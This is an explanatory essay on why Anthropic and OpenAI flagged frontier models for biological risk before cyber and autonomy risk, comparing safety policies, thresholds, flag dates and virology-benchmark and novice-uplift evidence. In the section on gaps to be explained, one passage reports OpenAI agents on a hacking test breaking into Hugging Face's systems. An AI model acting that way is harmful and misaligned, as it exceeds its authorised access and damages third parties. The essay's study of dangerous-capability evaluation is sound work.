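# Why frontier AI models were flagged for biological risk before cyber and autonomy risk

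## What does it mean to flag a model for a dangerous capability?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers test each new model for abilities that could contribute to mass harm. Each developer follows a safety policy, a public document in which it names the kinds of harm it is concerned about, sets a capability threshold for each, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that may have reached one. In 2025 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that their new models might be able to help people make biological weapons. At that point, neither had made a comparable decision about cyberattacks or about AI systems that do AI research.

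A flag is a developer's public decision to treat a model as having, or possibly having, a dangerous capability. If the model's dangerous ability reaches a certain level, called a capability threshold, then the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, described this principle as one of if-then commitments.

Biological risk is usually part of a wider category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Cyber risk covers both helping people attack computer systems and automating such attacks. Autonomy risk concerns a model's ability to do AI research or long technical work without people, which the policies call AI R&D or self-improvement. The worry is that this ability could speed up AI progress until the people who oversee it cannot keep pace.

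### The three policies

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that governed its 2025 biological flag, set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for autonomous AI research. It required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that may have crossed the lower CBRN threshold. These protections consist of measures to stop users from misusing the model and security to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations and promised only continuing assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, plus one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and another for automated research.

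OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold must have safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold must have them during development. The framework is reserved for "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also tracks a risk this closely only if it is measurable. In this version, OpenAI dropped nuclear weapons from the tracked risks, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

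Google published its policy in May 2024. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and they cover CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. To set them, Google maps the main paths by which a model could contribute to a disaster, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It sets an alert threshold below each level to give earlier warning.

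All three companies assess their models in similar ways. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full round of tests when a model was markedly more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning had accumulated. It tested versions without safety training, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. It can then order slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. Neither company flags a model on the basis of a score alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

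### Uplift and rule-out tests

Most thresholds in biology, and some in cyber, are based on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated alternative (the baseline). OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever is publicly available at the time, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), a paper from the industry's safety body. A baseline that is regularly updated can hide a growing danger, because each new model is compared with tools that already include its predecessors. A fixed baseline becomes less representative over time of the options a real attacker has.

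There is also no agreed threshold for how much uplift counts. The policies use words like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgment in interpreting them. Suppose that one in five people finish a task with the internet alone and two in five finish it with a model. Readers could disagree about whether that uplift is significant, because the success rate doubled but most people still failed.

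The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other only the internet, and compare the results. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) draws on early results from such a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work. These trials are slow. Anthropic supported one, and more powerful models were already available by the time it ended.

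Developers therefore use a quicker check called a rule-out test. If a model fails it, the developer concludes that the model is safely below the threshold. Google's multiple-choice questions in biology work this way. An attacker would need the kind of information they cover, so a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be much help. But that information is not enough to cause harm, so a high score does little to show that a model is dangerous. For autonomy, Anthropic chose software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that cannot do a wide range of these without help cannot replace a junior researcher, but passing does not settle whether a model could.

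Dangerous capabilities are harder to rule out once models stop failing the tests for them. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests do not establish that the risk is high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity." The same has been happening with autonomy. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant research threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

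### Over the line, not ruled out, or early warning

A developer can say that a model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous capability, that the developer cannot rule this out, or that the model has triggered an early warning. These are quite different statements, but news reports tend to merge them.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI made the first two side by side. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High in cyber capability. For Astra, a model still in development, it wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

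The biological flags of 2025 were of the "cannot rule out" kind. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, *Activating ASL-3 protections* stated that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections and might remove them if further testing cleared it. Anthropic later explained that the model's test results had improved to the point where the company could not confidently exclude uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical education. That was enough under the 2025 policy, which required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In a footnote, the company had anticipated "a substantial period" in which this would happen to models not demonstrably close to the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* also treated that product as High in biology as a precaution,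 without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Google also said at first that it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN threshold. It has since withdrawn that statement, reporting that later analysis placed the model below the threshold.

An early warning is a weaker claim than either of the others. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that the company sets alert thresholds "significantly below" the real ones, so that if a model does not reach the alert, no model built before the next round of testing should reach the real threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert while solving 4 of 12 hard challenges on Google's broader hacking benchmark. Google concluded that the model was still below the real threshold, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The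 alert was a forecast about later models, so an alert alone does not count as a flag. The gap between the two levels can be wide. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer one, and Google still placed it above the alert threshold and below the real one.

Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, conflates two of these statements. The headline credits the product with the ability to aid bioweapon development, and the article explains that the High classification means the model can give novices meaningful assistance. A few paragraphs later, Nolan reports that OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu said the company had no definitive evidence of this. The two are easy to confuse because developers apply the same safeguards whether or not the capability has been shown. Anthropic put filters on what Claude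 Opus 4 could read and write about CBRN weapons, along with more than 100 security controls, just as it would have done for a model that had clearly reached the capability threshold. But the flag does not prove the capability, and a reader who thinks it does will also misread the order in which the flags came.

### A notation for comparing the domains

No developer computes whether to raise a flag. A rough formula nonetheless helps to keep the possible reasons apart, provided that nobody mistakes it for something in the policies; it is a device for this comparison only. Let c stand for the capability that the developer has measured, u for the uncertainty of the measurement, k for the caution that the developer applies to that uncertainty, and T for the threshold. A flag goes up when

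c + k·u ≥ T

When k is zero, the developer flags a model only for capabilities its tests have demonstrated. As k rises, the developer gives more weight to uncertainty, until it is in effect demanding proof of safety. Among real policies, Google's comes closest to this. When Google decides whether a model may have reached a threshold, it adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threat. OpenAI similarly treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

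"Over the line" then means that c alone reaches T. "Cannot rule out" means that c falls short but c + k·u does not. Google's alert is a separate, lower level that c can reach on its own, and the gap between it and T allows for progress before the next test, whereas k·u allows for error in the present one. (In practice the two blur. Anthropic's 2025 policy also asked whether foreseeable improvements after testing could carry a model over the line.)

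An invented example shows how two domains with the same measured capability can be flagged at different times. Suppose a developer scores a model from 0 to 100 and the score rises by 5 points with each release. In the reference domain, c is 50, u is 10, k is 1 and T is 70. The sum is 60, which is 10 points below T, so the flag comes two releases later. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| Domain | c | u | k | T | c + k·u | Flag |
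|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50 | 10 | 1 | 70 | 60 | Two releases later |
| Less certain measurement | 50 | 20 | 1 | 70 | 70 | Now |
| More caution | 50 | 10 | 2 | 70 | 70 | Now |
| Lower line | 50 | 10 | 1 | 60 | 60 | Now |
| More capable model | 60 | 10 | 1 | 70 | 70 | Now |

The model is better at the dangerous task only in the last row. The flags would have the same dates in all four cases, so the dates alone cannot explain why biology came first.

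Two of the proposed explanations concern c. The first is that biology tasks may depend more on knowledge, which language models acquired early. The second is that a person may carry out the long-horizon part of the work, meaning the many dependent steps that take a skilled worker hours or days, leaving the model less to do than in an autonomous cyberattack or research project. The claim that developers set a lower threshold for biology concerns T.

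The claim that they demanded less proof is about k, and there could be decent reasons for k to differ between domains. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences against CBRN weapons to keep pace with the threat, but it thought that in cyber the same capabilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

Better measurement makes u smaller, so if biology was easier to measure, its flag should have come later rather than earlier. Good tests can hasten a flag only by letting a developer see c rising or set a threshold in the first place. OpenAI's rule, for example, is to track only measurable risks. Tests that models have outgrown also hasten a flag, because they leave u large when c is close to T.

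## Did the biological flags really come first?

Biological flags came first at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google, where the first model to reach an alert threshold did so in cyber. Anthropic and OpenAI each flagged a model for biology more than six months before flagging one for cyber, and well over a year before either flagged one for autonomy. The table lists the decisions that establish this order, including some in which a developer tested a model and decided against a flag. It omits xAI and Meta, as well as Google's models after Gemini 3 Pro, so the pattern at these three companies may not hold for the whole industry.

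| Developer | Date | Model | Domain | Decision | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | ASL-3 safeguards | Not ruled out |
| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Limited release | None of the three (no threshold) |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Autonomy | Threshold not crossed | No flag |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Expected models | Autonomy | Threshold met | Over the line, on a forecast |
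| OpenAI | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology | High | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Cyber | Below High | No flag |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | High | Over the line, by OpenAI's wording in August |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Autonomy | Below High | No flag |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Critical | Over the line |
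| OpenAI | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Autonomy | High | Over the line |
| Google | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Alert reached | Early warning |
| Google | Later in 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert reached, threshold in doubt | Not ruled out, later withdrawn |
| Google | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | Alert reached | Early warning |

"Biology" is shorthand for a wider category at all three companies. Anthropic and Google assess CBRN weapons together. OpenAI pairs biology with chemistry, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company rates the pair by its biological tests because a biological attack could do more harm than a chemical one.

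### Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2, its baseline standard. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude Opus 4, did not need anything stronger, but acknowledged that models in the near future might. Anthropic then put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution and ruled out the need for anything stricter. It designed the new safeguards against misuse only to prevent extended help with CBRN weapons, so they added little protection against a user who wanted help with a cyberattack.

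Anthropic's cyber flag does not fit any of the three kinds of statement, because they all place a model in relation to a threshold and Anthropic had none for cyber. In spring 2026, the company limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its cyber capabilities. That was a flag, since Anthropic publicly treated the model as dangerous. It was also a stricter response than the one in biology, where Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still has no cyber threshold.

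The lack of a cyber threshold could by itself have delayed the cyber flag. Anthropic had to make a decision about CBRN even when tests were inconclusive, but under its cyber policy, no test result required it to do more than keep assessing. If an earlier Claude model's cyber capabilities had been worrying enough to justify restrictions, Anthropic could still have released it as usual without crossing any of its own thresholds. The roughly one-year gap between Anthropic's CBRN and cyber flags is therefore poor evidence of what its models could do at the time.

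Automated research did have a threshold, but Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below it in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5 to be below it in July. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, in its amended S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It based the declaration on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold covers expected speed-ups in AI progress as well as observed ones.

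This formally puts Anthropic over the line, but in substance it is a forecast and does not change the July finding about Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did not date its biological flag in the same way. If an expectation about future models had been enough for CBRN too, the company might have raised that flag with Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it acknowledged that stronger safeguards could soon be necessary. By the same standard, Anthropic's biological flag probably preceded its autonomy flag by more than the table suggests.

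### OpenAI, with a threshold in every domain

OpenAI's record allows a fairer comparison because the company already had a High threshold in biology, cyber and self-improvement when it released ChatGPT agent. The system cards (safety reports) for its later models give ratings in all three. OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its August 2025 GPT-5 release, the same biological rating as ChatGPT agent, and kept that rating for later models in the series.

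OpenAI flagged cyber risk later than biological risk. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), dated 18 December, treated GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, as High in biology but below High in cyber and self-improvement. OpenAI expected models to cross the cyber threshold soon. Seven weeks later, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated a model as High in cyber for the first time, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

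Very little separated the two models on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each one took skill in discovering advanced exploits, in automating an attack from start to finish, and in working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. It had a benchmark for each skill:

- **Discovery:** professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string.
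- **Automation:** Cyber Range, a set of multi-step operations in a simulated network.
- **Consistency:** CVE-Bench, in which a model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges and averaged over three attempts at each.

GPT-5.2-Codex had not performed consistently enough to reach the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex matched it on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. This made it the first model to meet OpenAI's thresholds on all three benchmarks, although it left some Cyber Range scenarios unsolved.

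The date of the cyber flag therefore depended partly on how much consistency OpenAI required. If it had required slightly less, it might have flagged GPT-5.2-Codex in December, still five months after the biology flag. OpenAI also regarded success on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, partly because Cyber Range lacked the defences and monitoring that an attacker would meet at a hardened target. A company that waited for proof of High capability would have raised the cyber flag later than February.

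It would also have delayed the biological flag. The biological results for GPT-5.3-Codex were mixed. Every model that OpenAI compared beat the median expert's score of 22.1 percent on virology troubleshooting questions, but none reached the median expert's 42 percent on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI kept the High rating, as it had for the other models in the series.

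After February, cyber risk overtook biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, treats the models Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both domains and finds none of them High in self-improvement. Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and assemble parts of exploits, but in testing could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves. OpenAI thought both were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an opportunity that might shrink as models improved.

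It narrowed within two months. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was at the Critical level in cyber. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level, its first Critical rating for any model. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

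The evidence for this rating was much more direct than in February. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that those flaws had appeared in the training data, so it assembled 20 more recent ones. Astra succeeded on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits from them. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first.

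The biology rating had meanwhile stayed at High. OpenAI gave Astra that rating, still as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change it. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for that level, but OpenAI was considering retiring two of those three because they may now be too easy for models. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 56 percent, far above the threshold of 31 percent, which OpenAI set at about the level of the 80th-percentile expert. On 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 41 percent, below the threshold of 54 percent. It passed none of the four tests for the Critical level.

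More than a year after its first biological flag, OpenAI still had not established that any model was over the High threshold in biology, but it had found one over the Critical threshold in cyber, where it had started later.

The autonomy flag came last. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models were Critical in cyber and High in biology, but only Astra met the High threshold in self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had expected the self-improvement result and gave OpenAI credit for admitting it. Mowshowitz doubted that the two models deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident.

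OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, so a model it kept for internal use may have reached that level earlier. Most of OpenAI's dates have a similar weakness. It publishes system cards when it releases products, so the public may learn of a flag long after a model has the capability. This matters most for self-improvement, because a developer can use a model for AI research without releasing it.

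### Google, where the cyber alert came first

Google tested the same models for cyber and CBRN risk, and the cyber alert came first. According to Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. The CBRN alert came later, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which also reached the cyber threshold.

This does not mean that Google flagged cyber first, since an alert alone is not a flag and Google confirmed that both of these models were below the cyber threshold itself. Its first statement about Deep Think and CBRN, which it later withdrew, does count as a flag by the standard applied to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Up to Gemini 3 Pro, then, Google had raised no flag for cyber and either one or none for CBRN, depending on whether a withdrawn flag counts.

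The order of Google's alerts still counts against the view that biology was bound to come first. If models became dangerous in biology well before they did in cyber, the biology alert should have gone off first. How strongly the order counts against that view depends on how far each alert threshold is below the real threshold. Google sets the alert thresholds separately for each domain, so a low one in cyber would trigger an early alert even if models were no closer to real danger there.

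By November 2025, cyber was the only one of Google's risk domains with an active alert. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the alert threshold for cyber but not for CBRN, where Google found its answers accurate and sometimes usable but generally not new or detailed enough to give an attacker significant help. It also stayed below the threshold for harmful manipulation. In machine learning research, it did better than its predecessors, especially on two tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, but its overall score was still well below the alert threshold.

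These results are not directly comparable with those for Deep Think. Google DeepMind introduced the third version of its framework on 22 September 2025, after testing Deep Think and before reporting on Gemini 3 Pro. The CBRN alert may therefore have lapsed because Google changed how it assessed models. The cyber alert remained in place under both versions.

### The gaps to be explained

An explanation has to account for why biology came first at Anthropic and OpenAI, the cyber alert came first at Google, and autonomy came last at all three. OpenAI's dates are the hardest to dismiss, because the company had a High threshold in every domain and tested for all of them. Its first cyber flag came a little under seven months after its first biological flag, and its first autonomy flag came a little over nine months after that.

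Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological flags were two months apart, and their autonomy flags were a week apart, on 10 and 17 November 2026. This makes it less likely that the order of the flags is an accident of one company's tests or release schedule. But the two companies follow each other's work closely, so the second flag in each pair is not independent evidence. Also, Anthropic's autonomy flag was a forecast, while OpenAI's was a finding about a finished model.

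None of these dates marks the first time a model did damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical in cyber, and it says Astra, the first to get that rating, was not involved. The biological flags of 2025, by contrast, were based on what models did in tests. Some biosecurity researchers say dangerous cyber capability arrived before dangerous biological capability. If they are right, the models' abilities alone cannot explain the order of the flags, and at least part of that order must come from where developers set their thresholds and how much proof they wanted.

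## Did biology come first because it rewards knowledge?

Language models learn by reading. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text and only afterwards teach them to use tools and work through long tasks. The earliest dangers may therefore have come from what models knew, and the later ones from what they could do. Applied to the flags, the argument goes like this:

1. The training text includes much of the scientific literature, so a general-purpose model picks up a great deal of biology whether or not its developer wants it to.
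2. Much of what stops a novice in biology is missing knowledge, including advice on what to do when an experiment fails.
3. A model can supply that advice in conversation, without doing any of the work.
4. Models should therefore become useful to someone making a biological weapon before they can carry out a cyberattack or a research project by themselves.

In terms of the earlier formula, c should have risen sooner in biology than elsewhere.

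Anthropic gave its own version of the argument in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), published a little over three months after it flagged Claude Opus 4. It says models learn biology as they learn everything else, from sources such as papers, books and online discussions. Unlike a website, a good enough model could help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure by pointing to reliable information, supplying know-how that is seldom published, and interpreting data as it comes in. The argument also requires that models know a lot but can do little alone, and Anthropic conceded that Claude could not yet do science autonomously at an expert level.

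Anthropic gave two reasons for the focus on biology in reply to sceptics who wonder why every developer's safety policy mentions it when language models are generalists. A biological attack could be unusually severe, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Materials have also become cheaper and easier to get, which leaves know-how as a larger part of the remaining barrier. These reasons were not meant to explain why biology came before cyber, and only the one about materials supports the knowledge argument. Severity is a reason to set a lower threshold in biology, or to demand less proof, whatever the models know.

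The premise about what stops a novice is the most doubtful. Biologists rely heavily on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people seldom write down, and it is not obvious how a model could learn it from text. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides this knowledge into three kinds. A chatbot largely cannot supply somatic knowledge, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small, poorly documented adjustments to a procedure that an experienced person could put into words. Communal knowledge is spread among specialists in different fields. A model trained on text from all those fields could plausibly supply the last two kinds.

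For some time, there was little evidence that models added anything to an internet search. Anthropic acknowledges that a 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people made with a language model and those they made with the internet alone. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the models available in December 2024 still did not meaningfully raise the risk above what the internet already allowed, and information was only one step in a process that also requires physical materials. In January 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described models that wrote better technical plans than experts with doctorates, but called their practical use to novices uncertain.

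*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, had already replied to the point about the chain. It argues that supplies and equipment may not stay hard to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around such shortages. This is a good reason to test knowledge, but it does not establish that knowledge is the main thing a novice lacks.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

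The best-known evidence for the argument comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed to measure troubleshooting rather than textbook recall. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 of them include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience, other experts reviewed them blind, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. SecureBio also left out material it judged too hazardous, so the test covers standard methods that can be used for good or harm.

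To set a baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1 percent. The scoring is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. If an expert judges each of seven statements correctly 80 percent of the time, and the judgments are independent, the expert gets the whole question right 0.8⁷ of the time, or 21 percent. Someone who judged 89 percent of the statements correctly would score 44 percent. Doubling the experts' score may therefore take only a moderate improvement in judgment.

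The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. Later models extended the lead:

| Model | Version or test date | Score | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | About 54% | All |

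The figures for GPT-5.5 come from SecureBio's pre-release tests, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI's own score of 56 percent for GPT-6 Astra continues the trend.

Models that anyone can download have caught up with the experts too. SecureBio revised the test in July 2026, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 such models on the revised version's 107 text-only questions. Reflection's model, Beam, scored 52 percent and the best of the others scored 56.4 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for experts.

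Few people expected this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity had predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030.

SecureBio's explanation for the result fits the knowledge argument well. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. An individual virologist has usually worked with a limited set of techniques, whereas a model has learned bits of advice from hundreds of specialists through papers, forums and patents. Know-how that is tacit for any one scientist may therefore already be written down in pieces across many sources, which a model can combine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also accepts that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

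The release date of Gemini 1.5 Pro supports the same conclusion. The model came out months before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, so a model evidently did not need that training to outperform most virologists on this test.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) used a wider range of tests. It ran each of 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times on eight benchmarks covering areas from genetics and cloning to virology and biosecurity. The best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 did twice as well as the experts. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult benchmarks. Prompting a model to reason step by step made little difference, although the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and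 Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually helped. Most of the ability seems to have come from knowledge in the models' training data, with some further gain from reasoning.

Models are not so far ahead on every test. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) collects several comparisons from that spring. On the theoretical questions of WMDP, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 percent and human experts 60 percent. On two tests of practical laboratory protocols, models were about level with the experts. o3 scored 78 percent to the experts' 79 on one, and o4-mini scored 34 percent to the experts' 38 on the other. On OpenAI's open-ended protocol questions, even GPT-6 Astra was just short of the median expert, so it is too broad to say that models, even recent ones, are better than experts at biology.

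### Can novices use what the models know?

A model's test score does not measure how much a novice would gain from using the model. SecureBio itself raises the objection that a person needs considerable expertise just to ask such detailed questions. It answers that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only advice based on experience would help. A 2026 trial tested part of this claim.

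*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, ran the trial jointly. It covered eight benchmarks, and participants did all the work on computers.

Participants in the internet-only condition could not use even Google's AI summaries, while those in the other condition could consult several models and compare the answers. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one condition. They had up to 13 hours for the most demanding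 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues describe the participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the gain if read as a ratio of scores. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is still a large increase, somewhat more than threefold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with models, above the experts' 22.2 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices went from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, while experts scored 31 percent. On general molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3 percent, below the experts' 32.5 percent.

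Only one benchmark, a long virology exercise, showed no gain. Participants with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. All participants had received the key scientific paper for the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the exercise a test of reading the literature rather than finding it. If they are right, the result supports the knowledge argument, because models stopped helping once everyone had the relevant text. But the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is weak evidence.

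In the trial, models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the score of the novices with models. Many participants did not know when to trust a correct answer. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model would help a beginner, at least until people become better at using one.

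The trial has other limitations. Some participants had experience testing or prompting models, which makes them unusual novices. Participants also knew which condition they were in. And they received each problem ready-made, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it, which is the difficulty SecureBio's critics have in mind. The trial is good evidence that models pass on specialist knowledge to people who lack it, but only physical trials can settle whether those people could use it at a laboratory bench.

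Only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study, and Zhang and colleagues found that using it had no significant effect on the results. The other main models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and no developer had flagged any of these for biology. So models that their developers placed below the threshold for a biology flag were already giving novices a big advantage on knowledge questions.

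### The models that passed without a flag

Anthropic's own tests count more directly against the argument. Claude Opus 4 did not score noticeably higher than the models before it on the two tests that measured expert knowledge of virology and of weapons. It should have if growing knowledge had triggered the biological flag.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the Virology Capabilities Test. But Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had already passed the experts' score of 22.1 percent, and Anthropic released both under its baseline standard.

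Anthropic had also changed its criterion. When it released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it looked for consistent expert-level performance across every subfield of virology. By May, a model only had to match the experts' average. Sonnet 3.7 would have met the May criterion.

The other test consisted of 33 questions about biological weapons, written by biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte. Experts graded the model's answers by hand and compared them with answers given in the summer of 2024 by people ranging from novices with a scientific or technical degree to specialists with a relevant doctorate. Anthropic's criterion was that a model equal or beat these specialists on more than 80 percent of the questions, which it put at 27 of the 33. Opus 4 beat them on 17.

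| Model | Virology test | Weapons-knowledge questions | Biological flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) | Above experts | 18 of 33 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Above experts | 18 of 33 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Above experts | 17 of 33 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Above experts | 17 of 33 | Yes |

Opus 4's lower score is weak evidence that it knew less than its predecessor. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable, and in February it had reported 17 rather than 18 for Sonnet 3.7. With only 33 questions, chance alone could easily move a score by two or three. But the argument depends on an increase, and there is no sign of one. Neither test separates Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without a flag.

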